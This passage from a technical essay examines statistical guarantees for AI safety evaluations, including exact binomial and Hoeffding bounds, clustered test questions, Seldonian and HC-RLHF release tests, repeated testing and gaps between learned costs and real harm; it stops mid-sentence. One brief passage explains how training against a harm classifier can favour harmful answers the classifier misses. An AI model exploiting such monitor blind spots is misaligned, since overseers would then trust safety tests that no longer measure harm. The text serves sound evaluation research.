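Normal error bars are easiest to justify when tests are large and failures are common. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple settings. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly. The normal and Wilson half-widths are both 1.3 percentage points, while Hoeffding's is 1.9. Miller also uses the normal approximation to plan tests, and calculates that under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions.

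Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so using them avoids having to guess whether n is large enough.

The accuracy of a normal interval for a failure rate depends on the expected number of failures, so n alone doesn't show whether a test is large enough. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a developer tests it on 5,000, so that the expected number of failures is five. The 95% normal interval then lies entirely below the true rate about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

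### No failures in 300 trials

A developer who sees no failures in n trials can calculate an upper limit in one line. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact limit is the p at which this chance equals δ:

upper limit = 1 − δ^(1/n).

When a test of n cases finds no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n. For n = 300 it is 1.0%. (The 1.22% above is a little higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for errors on each side.) Hoeffding's inequality gives √(ln 20/600), or 7.1%, and the normal interval runs from zero to zero. The bootstrap interval does too, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that intervals based on Student's t-distribution also shrink to zero width.

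The gap widens as the target gets stricter. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compare the number of trials without a failure that each method needs to certify a rate of at most α:

exact: ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α));

Hoeffding: ln(1/δ) / (2α²).

The number of trials needed to certify a failure rate below α grows like 1/α with the exact method and like 1/α² with Hoeffding's inequality. To certify a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 2,995 trials by the exact method and 1.5 million by Hoeffding's inequality. At 99.9999% confidence (δ = 10⁻⁶), the exact method needs about 13,800 trials.

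The Wilson limit is unreliable as a one-sided limit because it is slightly too optimistic at the usual confidence level and much too pessimistic at a very high one. With no failures in 300 trials, the Wilson limit at δ = 0.05 is 0.89%, which is below the exact limit. If the true failure rate is 0.9%, the Wilson limit falls below it 6.6% of the time, more than the 5% that δ allows. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same data give a Wilson limit of 7.0% and an exact limit of 4.5%.

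A test that finds no failures also can't show that the failure rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which sampling found no harmful output, so the Clopper–Pearson lower limit was zero. When the true rate is small, getting a lower limit above zero can take a very large number of samples.

### Valid at every n, but very different in width

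Hoeffding's limit is so poor here because it always allows for the worst-case variance, unlike other limits that are valid at finite n. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits and the number of trials without a failure needed to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%.

| Method | 0 failures in 300 | 20 failures in 200 | Trials to certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 1.0% | 14.2% | 2,995 |
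| Chernoff | 1.0% | 16.0% | 2,995 |
| Betting | 1.0% | 15.6% | about 3,100 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.9% | 20.1% | about 8,600 |
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | 18.7% | 1.5 million |

The betting figure in the third column is the average limit that Zhou and Wang found in simulations with 200 trials and a true rate of 10%. The other betting figures follow from their betting rule.

The Chernoff limit allows every rate p for which n · KL(p̂, p) is at most ln(1/δ). It uses the version of Hoeffding's inequality that did well for rare upsets earlier, solved here for an unknown rate. When p̂ = 0, KL(0, p) equals −ln(1 − p), so the Chernoff and exact limits are identical. The Chernoff limit also holds for averages of graded scores between 0 and 1, to which the binomial distribution doesn't apply.

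In its standard one-sided form, the empirical Bernstein limit adds to p̂

√(2 · (sample variance) · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Without the second term, the limit would equal the observed failure rate whenever the sample variance is zero. The term also makes the method worse than Hoeffding's with 20 failures in 200, where it alone adds 4.3 percentage points. But it shrinks like 1/n, so for rare failures the method soon becomes better than Hoeffding's as the sample grows.

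Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate mean m. For each m, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every observation at odds that would be fair if m were the true mean. If m is the true mean, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, so Ville's inequality applies as it did to the forecasts behind confidence sequences. The confidence set contains every m for which the gambler's wealth hasn't yet reached 1/δ.

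A gambler who stakes everything on "no failure" multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) on each test without a failure. After n such tests, the money reaches 1/δ exactly when (1 − m)ⁿ = δ, so this bet also gives the exact limit. But a single failure would bankrupt the gambler, so practical rules stake less and give a slightly higher limit.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact method is at least as good as the alternatives in the table. Betting is more useful for graded scores, such as a harmfulness rating from 0 to 1, because its intervals adapt to the spread of the scores. In one example from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. A Chernoff interval allows for the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with the same mean, which is 0.43, so in large samples it would be about six times too wide.

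Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, prove that as n grows, a well-chosen betting interval is no wider than a Bernstein interval calculated from the true variance. At 95% confidence, the betting interval may still be up to 39% wider than the normal interval. They also prove a lower limit on the width of any valid interval for bounded data. For small δ, the betting interval's width matches this limit up to a factor of two and a term that grows with log n.

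Concentration inequalities therefore differ in how many samples they need. Certifying a failure rate of 0.1% takes 500 times as many samples with Hoeffding's inequality as with the exact binomial limit, although both have the same finite-sample guarantee. The objection that finite-sample guarantees require too many samples for rare failures applies to Hoeffding's inequality, not to finite-sample guarantees in general.

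### Questions that share a source

These limits all assume independent trials, but test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or many variants of one template. If a model fails on one variant, it will probably fail on others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. For every pair of questions in the same group, the variance calculation includes the product of their scores' deviations from the mean. On DROP, a reading test, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

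Clustered standard errors need many groups to work well. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with grouped questions, ordinary and clustered normal intervals both had the wrong coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage, but its prior matched the process that generated the data. Anglin finds that when several texts come from each person, an interval should be calculated with both a smaller effective sample size and fewer degrees of freedom.

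Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, asked whether one can predict the loss of precision before running a test. The classical formula multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, ρ was about 0.74. Ten variants of each of ten templates are then worth about 13 independent problems instead of 100.

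The score's standard deviation rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 9.2 with ten, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because variation between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository.

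Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data. In pilots on 15 separate questions, the median predicted increase in the standard deviation was a factor of 3.49 and the median measured increase was a factor of 3.52, though single pilots were off by up to 16%. The prediction also had to account for drawing templates without replacement from a small pool. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect brought coverage on new questions to 93%. For SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier systems were almost as good a pilot as those of ten.

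The method did less well when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Its coverage was then 76% with ten templates. This matters for safety tests because an attacker can also try many times. ρ differs between models, so a value from an earlier model may be wrong for the next one.

Neither approach works for a test with no failures. Every deviation from the mean is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, and widening an interval of zero width changes nothing. A finite-sample limit is still available if the developer draws the sources independently and treats each one as a single observation, scored by the share of its prompts that fail. Suppose a test uses ten variants of each of 30 attack templates, and none of the 300 prompts succeeds. The Chernoff limit on the average failure rate across templates is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, compared with 1.0% if the prompts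 were treated as independent. The 9.5% limit holds for any correlation within a template, and writing 100 variants of each template instead of ten wouldn't lower it.

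## Does a held-out safety test deliver the error rate it promises?

A developer can use an upper limit on harm to decide whether to release a new model. The developer computes the limit from prompts not used in training, releases the model if the limit is below a threshold, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the limit has failure probability δ, an unsafe model should pass with probability at most δ. Whether that holds in practice depends on how the developer computes the limit and how many times they run the test.

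### Constraining the algorithm instead of the model

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), made this rule into a general framework. A user supplies a failure probability δ and a measure of harm g, scaled so that a model θ is unsafe when g(θ) is above zero. The designer must then supply a training algorithm a that satisfies

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

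where D is the dataset. They call such an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. As with the earlier guarantees, the probability is over repeated draws of the data.

Seldonian algorithms usually split the data in two. They use the first part to choose one candidate model and the second to compute an upper limit on the candidate's harm. If the limit is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe because the user can keep an existing model.

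The split matters because training searches through many candidates. If an algorithm tested 100 unsafe candidates on the same data and returned any that passed, each might have a 10% chance of passing, and the union bound would allow the probability of returning an unsafe candidate to be as high as 1. Training compares far more than 100 candidates and tends to select those that look safe by luck. The second part of the data doesn't influence which candidate is chosen, so that luck doesn't carry over to the test.

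An algorithm that never returns anything is also Seldonian, so a useful one must return good models reasonably often. How often it does so depends heavily on the bound. In one example, Thomas and colleagues predicted job applicants' aptitude while limiting the difference in average prediction error between two groups. The algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more often than not with Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 10,000 with Student's t-test. The t-test is the normal approximation with a slightly larger multiplier to account for estimating the standard deviation from the data. It is exact if the observations are normal. Over 200 trials at each sample size, the Hoeffding version never returned a predictor that broke the limit, and the t-test version did so less often than the 5% allowed.

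They call the t-test version quasi-Seldonian because it relies on the reasonable but false assumption that the averages are normal. They defend it on the grounds that t-tests and the bootstrap are common even in high-risk medical research. But they ask researchers to state such assumptions clearly, and they warn against relabelling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the assumption holds.

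### Earlier tests of three kinds of bound

The approach grew out of work on online advertising, where a company wants to estimate how well a new policy would do before running it. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) took records of an old policy's decisions and weighted the reward in each record by how likely its actions were under the new policy relative to the old one. The weighted rewards have the same mean as the new policy's rewards, but the weight for a record of 20 actions is a product of 20 probability ratios, which can be enormous.

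In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, a weighted reward could in theory exceed a billion, but the largest of 100,000 was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 for the true mean, which must lie between 0 and 1, and an empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues obtained a lower limit of 0.154 by capping the weighted rewards before applying the empirical Bernstein inequality, with the best cap at around 100. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower limit on the capped mean is also valid for the true mean.

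This works for a lower limit on reward but not for an upper limit on harm, because capping the harm scores of the worst answers would make the upper limit too low.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same three researchers compared the capped bound with the t-test and a bootstrap. They used each method to compute 95% lower limits on the mean of a distribution with a long upper tail. The capped bound never failed in 100,000 trials. The t-test's failure rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew to 2,000, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. On the hill-climbing problem, the basic version of their algorithm needed 900 recorded runs to produce a safe improvement with the capped bound. A version that collects data in rounds needed as few as 50 with the bootstrap. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the reduction in data from using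 the bootstrap as an order of magnitude.

A long upper tail makes the t-test's lower limits too cautious and its upper limits too optimistic. With 20 draws from the distribution in that experiment, a standard correction for skewness puts the failure rate at about 1.5% for a 95% lower limit and about 8% for a 95% upper limit. Harm scores with a few very bad answers have the same kind of tail, and a safety test needs the upper limit, so the t-test's caution in that experiment is no reassurance about harm.

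### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, brought the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, has five steps:

1. Fit two Bradley–Terry models to human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness.
2. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set of m prompts.
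3. Train the policy to maximise reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping (mean cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) at or below τ, the highest acceptable mean cost.
4. Generate the trained policy's answers to the safety prompts and compute the upper limit (mean cost) + t · s/√m, where s is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution.
5. Return the policy if the limit is at most τ, and otherwise return No Solution Found.

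(The published pseudocode compares the limit with zero instead of τ, which is correct only when τ is zero.)

The term with K makes training deliberately pessimistic, so that the policy is likely to pass the test later. If a training step uses B answers,

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m,

where t_B and t_m are the Student quantiles for samples of size B and m. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The second term is twice the test's own margin, and the first allows for noisy estimates from small batches. They enforce the constraint with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. None of this affects the guarantee, which holds for any candidate, however badly trained.

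If the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, that policy's true mean cost is above τ, but its computed upper limit is at most τ because it passed the test. The limit is therefore below the true mean. A valid upper limit falls below the true mean with probability at most δ, so the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. This argument requires the safety prompts to be independent of the candidate, so the training algorithm may not use them.

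The t-test gives a valid limit in this sense only if the costs are normally distributed, which the theorem assumes. Costs are outputs of a neural network applied to varied answers, and there is no reason for them to be normal. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is exact only under normality and appeal to the central limit theorem for large m, so the promised failure rate of δ is approximate. By the definitions in the 2019 paper, which also has Philip Thomas as a senior author, HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian, and its theorem does what that paper warned against.

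Strong enough assumptions can even guarantee safety with certainty. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) ask people to label actions as safe or unsafe, and let the agent take only actions that are safe under every candidate rule consistent with the labels so far. The agent then never takes an unsafe action if the true rule is among the candidates and the labels are correct.

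The threshold is also a problem because comparisons determine costs, like rewards, only up to an added constant. Safe RLHF, the method that HC-RLHF extends, adds loss terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues drop these terms, so the human comparisons alone don't determine what a mean cost of zero stands for. A limit on the mean also lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers cost −1 and 10% cost 9, the mean is zero.

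### The price of a finite-sample test

An appendix gives a version of HC-RLHF with Hoeffding's inequality. If every cost lies between a and b, the upper limit is

(mean cost) + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

A cost model's outputs normally have no such bounds, so the developer has to impose them before the test, for example by passing the costs through a sigmoid. The highest cost in the sample isn't a valid substitute for b.

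The table uses the experiments' values of δ = 0.1 and 4,000 safety prompts, along with an illustrative cost range of 20 and standard deviation of 3. The safety margin is how far below τ the measured mean cost must be for the policy to pass. The chances of passing are calculated by assuming that the measured mean is normally distributed.

| Test | Safety margin | Chance of passing if the true mean is 0.2 below τ | Chance of passing if the true mean is at τ | Prompts needed for a margin of 0.06 |
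|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.06 | 99.8% | 10% | 4,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.15 | 85% | 0.07% | about 19,000 |
| Hoeffding | 0.34 | 0.2% | below one in a billion | about 125,000 |

A policy whose true mean cost is 0.2 below the threshold is safe, but the Hoeffding test almost always rejects it, while the t-test almost always accepts it. When a test rejects it, users keep a less helpful model, which may also be more harmful than the rejected one. Neither outcome counts as an error under the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit applications where doing nothing is unacceptable.

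A rejection also doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, since the sample may have been too small. To show that, a developer needs a lower bound on harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* proposes a way to get a useful one by steering generation towards harmful outputs while keeping the bound rigorous.

Because the empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance, it would give a developer a finite-sample guarantee with about five times as many prompts as the t-test needs, compared with 31 times as many for Hoeffding's inequality. Both ratios again fall as δ shrinks. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the margins are 0.23 for the t-test, 0.42 for empirical Bernstein and 0.83 for Hoeffding.

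HC-RLHF could probably have used the Hoeffding test without rejecting many more policies. If each training step used 128 answers (32 on each of four processors), K is about 0.50. With a standard deviation of 3, training then aims for a mean cost about 1.5 below τ, more than four times Hoeffding's margin. A policy that achieves this mean on new prompts would pass the Hoeffding test almost every time. The t-test has an advantage mainly for policies very close to the threshold, which the pessimistic constraint is meant to keep training from producing.

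For an average of 4,000 moderately skewed costs, the t-test's true error rate is close to the stated one when δ = 0.1. If the costs have a skewness of 2, like an exponential distribution, a policy exactly at the threshold passes about 10.4% of the time instead of 10%. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same skewness makes the true error rate about three times the stated one.

When harm is rare, the t-test's error rate can be far higher than promised, because its upper limit, like the normal interval's, is zero when a test finds no failures. Suppose the developer scores each answer as harmful (1) or harmless (0) and wants at most one harmful answer in 4,000. A model just over that maximum produces no harmful answers in 4,000 prompts 37% of the time, so it passes at least that often, although the promised error rate was 10%. It would not pass under the exact binomial limit, which is about one in 1,700 even when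 a sample of 4,000 contains no harmful answers.

### What the experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 new prompts, a GPT model judged the answers of the Llama version trained with HC-RLHF more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties. It judged them more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. These comparisons favour HC-RLHF, but they measure the quality of the policies, not the failure rate of the test.

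To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1, each time on a dataset of 1,000 examples, and checked the results on a large held-out set. None of the 30 returned policies was unsafe. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the promised 10%, and with only 28 runs it would have been above 10%. But the runs weren't independent, because the 30 datasets were bootstrap resamples of the same data. If the original data were unrepresentative, all 30 runs shared the problem.

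A bigger limitation is that all the candidates were safe and all passed the safety test, so a test that accepted every model would have produced the same result. The experiment is evidence that pessimistic training produces policies that are safe by the cost model's standard, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the t-test passes an unsafe policy.

A direct check would take less compute because it requires no retraining. One could take a single trained policy, compute its costs on a very large pool of prompts, and set τ just below their mean, which makes the policy slightly unsafe by definition. One could then draw thousands of samples of 4,000 prompts from the pool and count how often the policy passes the t-test. That fraction would estimate the test's true failure rate for realistic costs.

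In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set τ to 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with 72,000 training examples and one run at each value. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate, but the results suggest that the policy had plenty of room to reduce its costs. If training can bring the mean cost below −12, the extra margin of 0.34 needed for a test that doesn't assume normality is small. Even if the costs had a range of 60 instead of 20, Hoeffding's margin would be only about 1.

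### Trying again after a rejection

Developers whose model fails a test usually change something and try again. If they use new safety prompts each time, the chance that at least one unsafe model passes in k attempts is at most kδ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gave this limit as 2δ for any number of attempts, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to kδ. At δ = 0.1, the limit reaches 1 after ten attempts, so it no longer guarantees anything. If every candidate is exactly at the threshold and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 65%.

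A developer who plans for up to ten attempts can test each at δ = 0.01. In the example above, this raises the t-test's margin from 0.06 to 0.11 and Hoeffding's from 0.34 to 0.48.

Reusing the same safety prompts is riskier, because earlier results have already influenced the new candidate. Thomas and colleagues knowingly did this in their 2015 experiments so that the test set could grow with every round. They expected their conservative concentration bound to outweigh the bias. Errors stayed below 0.6% on the hill-climbing problem, against the 5% allowed, and they saw none on the other two problems. The t-test and bootstrap versions did equally well there, but those tests used lower bounds on reward, for which a long upper tail makes the t-test conservative.

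A stated error rate such as "δ = 0.1" is therefore incomplete. Under the 2019 framework, the user must name the harm measure and δ, and the designer should disclose any false assumptions. A reader also needs to know the number of attempts and whether the developer reused the safety prompts. For HC-RLHF, a full statement would be that a policy with mean cost above τ passes at most about 10% of the time on each attempt with new prompts, if the average cost is approximately normally distributed and the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

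### Newer designs

Two methods from 2026 change what the test certifies. *StepCOPS* (2026) is for developers who want to choose among several policies after seeing the results. It uses one part of the data to propose a minimum score for each policy and a separate part to test, with exact binomial probabilities, whether enough of the policy's answers reach that minimum. The guarantee covers only the scores, which come from automatic judges.

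StepCOPS uses Holm's method, a refinement of the union bound, to keep the total failure probability over K policies at or below δ. The strongest result has to pass at δ/K, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. This certifies at least as many policies as testing each one at δ/K, under the same overall limit. All the certificates hold at once, so the developer can pick any certified policy afterwards. The method abstains when there are too few prompts or too many policies. It needs no normal approximation, but the developer has to fix the candidates and the judges before the test.

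*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between releasing the new policy and keeping the old one. The method starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how many times more likely any answer can become under the new one. As the limit rises, the resulting policy moves from almost the safe policy to almost the new one. To choose the limit, the method reweights data from the safe policy to estimate the harm at each setting. It begins with the safest setting and raises the limit until the estimated harm, plus an allowance for the small sample, reaches the user's tolerance. The limit also keeps the weights from becoming enormous, as they did in the hill-climbing example.

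Their guarantee holds at finite sample sizes, but it bounds expected harm, averaged over possible calibration datasets as well as answers. A tolerance of 5% would permit a procedure that, for one dataset in ten, returns a policy that causes harm half the time, as long as it returns a harmless policy for the other nine. A Seldonian test with the same 5% limit on harm and δ = 0.05 would rule that out. But it would permit a procedure that returns an always-harmful policy in one run out of twenty, because δ limits how often the test fails, not how harmful the policy is when it does.

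## Which errors does neither kind of guarantee cover?

Every guarantee so far, whether it comes from a concentration inequality or a normal approximation, limits only sampling error, the distance between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. If that value differs from the one the developer cares about, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

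### Annotators who want different things

Suppose 70% of annotators value answer A above answer B by 1 unit of reward, and the other 30% value B above A by 3 units. The average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. If each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, A's share of wins is

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−3) ≈ 0.526.

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons therefore converges to a reward difference of ln(0.526/0.474) ≈ +0.10. With 100,000 independent comparisons, the 95% normal interval and Hoeffding's interval both run from about 0.09 to 0.12. These narrow intervals have the wrong sign, since the average reward difference is −0.2. A smaller sample would have been less misleading. The normal interval contains −0.2 about 65% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

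This happens because the logistic function flattens out, so a strong preference moves the win rate little more than a moderate one. However much the minority disliked A, A would still win 51% of comparisons. The error would not show up in the data either, since a Bradley–Terry model can fit any single win rate exactly. The sandwich formula would correct only the standard error around +0.10.

Training can magnify the mistake. With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's (τ = 0.02), a reward difference of 0.10 multiplies the odds of giving answer A by about 180. A model that gave A half the time before training would then give it more than 99% of the time.

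With more than two answers, the pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for annotators whose differences the reward model can't see, assuming unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

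The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. If we add an answer C that everyone values 1 unit below B and compare all pairs equally often, A beats C 65% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. B's average win rate is then 60% and A's is 59%, so the pooled fit now ranks B first, although no one's preference between A and B has changed.

### Is the average the right target?

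Not everyone agrees that win rates are the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. An average of utilities would reflect the size of that harm, while win rates largely leave it out.

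Someone who favours majority rule would say that A is the right answer in the first example, since 70% of people prefer it. The units are also a problem, because a reward difference of 3 in the Bradley–Terry model means that a person chooses B 95% of the time. This shows that they choose consistently, but not that they care much. Treating the difference as strength of feeling assumes that consistency and strength go together in the same way for everyone. Halpern and colleagues regard the choice of rule as normative. They note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics say this rewards bland ones.

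A developer who does want the average needs different data. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the same person must compare the same two models on the same task several times. The number of repeats has to be of order log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility. Their method relies on a series for the reward difference of a person who prefers A with probability p:

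ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since pᵏ is the chance that A wins k comparisons in a row, d independent repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. A single comparison estimates only the first term, 2p − 1, which is the win rate rescaled. In the example above, the average over annotators is positive after seven terms and negative after eight, so this method would need eight judgments of the same pair from every annotator.

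Repeated judgments of the same pair from each person are hard to collect. A January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all pairs. The theory also assumes that repeated judgments are independent, but people who remember their first answer will probably repeat it, and the repeats then add no information.

### Seven people, 140 judgments

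Even when annotators want the same thing, several judgments by one person are not independent evidence about the population. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared short stories by different language models. Each student read 20 pairs of stories in the matchup between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and 60.0% of the 140 judgments favoured GPT-5. Three ways of calculating a 95% interval for that percentage give very different results.

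| What the calculation treats as independent | 95% interval for GPT-5's share |
|---|---|
| All 140 judgments (Wilson) | 51.7% to 67.7% |
| Annotators and story pairs, in a fitted model | 43.4% to 77.5% |
| Seven annotators only (Hoeffding) | 8.7% to 100% |

The middle row is the published interval, which is about as wide as one from 31 independent judgments. It is that wide because the students differed so much. Over all three matchups in the study, one student chose the reasoning model 37% of the time and another chose it 80% of the time. Resampling only the story pairs did not account for this variation, and GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of those resamples.

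The interval in the last row requires no model of how annotators differ, but it assumes that the seven are an independent sample from the population of interest. They were the most promising of 70 applicants. The interval's half-width is 51 percentage points however many stories each person reads. Reducing it to 5 points would require 738 annotators, whether each gives one judgment or a hundred.

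Treating votes as independent is still common. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, calculates its intervals by resampling 2,696 individual votes from seven annotators. Using AI judges doesn't solve the problem. *JABER* (2026) cites evidence that their errors are substantially correlated, so a panel of judges may provide much less independent information than its size suggests.

Clustered standard errors can correct the width of a confidence interval but not its centre. *OSCAR* (2026) makes this point about judges influenced by the order in which they see two answers. Grouping the judgments by prompt accounts for their dependence, but the interval remains centred on a biased estimate unless the model also includes the effect of order.

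### A learned cost in place of harm

High-Confidence Safe RLHF limits the mean of a learned cost. The quantity that matters is

mean harm = mean learned cost + mean of (harm − learned cost).

The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues bounds the first term on the right. Adding safety prompts tightens that bound but provides no information about the second term unless people also judge the new model's answers.

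The second term can be large even for a model that agreed with people in an earlier test. The study of short stories also used an ensemble of AI judges, chosen because its ratings correlated well (0.64) with human ratings of older stories. On the new stories, the ensemble preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while people gave that model 55% of their votes. For DeepSeek's two models, the ensemble preferred the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs, while people gave that model 43% of their votes. An exact 95% interval for the ensemble's preference over all 60 pairs runs from 91% to nearly 100%. This interval is valid for how often the ensemble would prefer the reasoning model on similar pairs, but it would be badly misleading about what readers prefer. These judgments concerned the quality of fiction, so they don't show how much harm a cost model would miss.

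Suppose a safety test uses a classifier that detects 80% of harmful answers, and it flags none of 2,995 answers. The exact upper limit on the rate of flagged answers is 0.1%, and dividing by 0.8 would give a limit of 0.125% on the rate of harmful answers. But the 80% comes from earlier answers. Training that penalises flagged answers favours harmful answers that the classifier misses, and if those are the only harmful answers left, the test puts no limit on their rate.

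### New prompts and new answers

Human feedback covers a small part of the cases a model will handle. Halpern and colleagues write that a reward model has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who weren't among the annotators. A held-out test has the same limits. If a test bounds a model's failure rate at 0.1%, but 5% of prompts after release are of a kind the test never included, the failure rate in use could be as high as 5.1%, even though the bound is still correct for the kinds of prompts tested.

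Training changes the answers a policy gives, but developers fit the reward model to answers from the starting model. If no reward in the model's class is exactly right, the best fit to those answers differs from the best fit to the current policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the usual reward estimate is then generally inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the right value even with unlimited data. Similarly, in the earlier example of people who notice which answer is better but not by how much, the best fit depended on which pairs they judged.

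The inconsistency begins after the first policy update and carries over to the policy gradient. It occurs only when the reward model is misspecified. If the model class contains the true reward and the comparisons cover every relevant direction, the estimate still converges to the true reward, though perhaps slowly.

### Error terms that more comparisons don't reduce

The reward model's inputs are sometimes wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that can't observe everything that matters, such as what a user believes or wants. It infers these things from the conversation, using a learned model of how they change and how they affect what the user writes. The reward model's features are computed from these inferences, so errors in the inferences cause errors in the features.

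Their finite-sample bound on the reward parameters has three terms. The first is the usual sampling error, of order √(d/n)/κ. The second comes from errors in the inferred beliefs, and the third from a regularisation term like the λ in Zhu and colleagues' bound. If ε is an upper bound on the average error of the beliefs, then with their choice of regularisation the last two terms are both of order √ε when ε is small. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce these two terms. It slightly increases them, because a union bound has to cover both recorded interactions in each of the n comparisons.

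These terms can be large. If the largest possible reward difference is 2 and ε is 0.01, the second and third parts add up to about 3.0 even with the best regularisation the theorem allows, so the bound is useless at every n. The actual error may be much smaller, and Zolnouri and Cayci ask readers to treat their result only as an upper bound.

The remedy is a better model of the hidden facts. A developer can learn this model from recorded interactions, without human comparisons. The guarantee for this step assumes that the model has the right form, that the past's influence on the hidden state fades quickly enough, and that the algorithm starts close to the true parameters.

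### Reweighting the old data

Importance weighting, which Thomas and colleagues used to evaluate new policies on old records, can also correct a reward model for policy drift. Each comparison gets the weight

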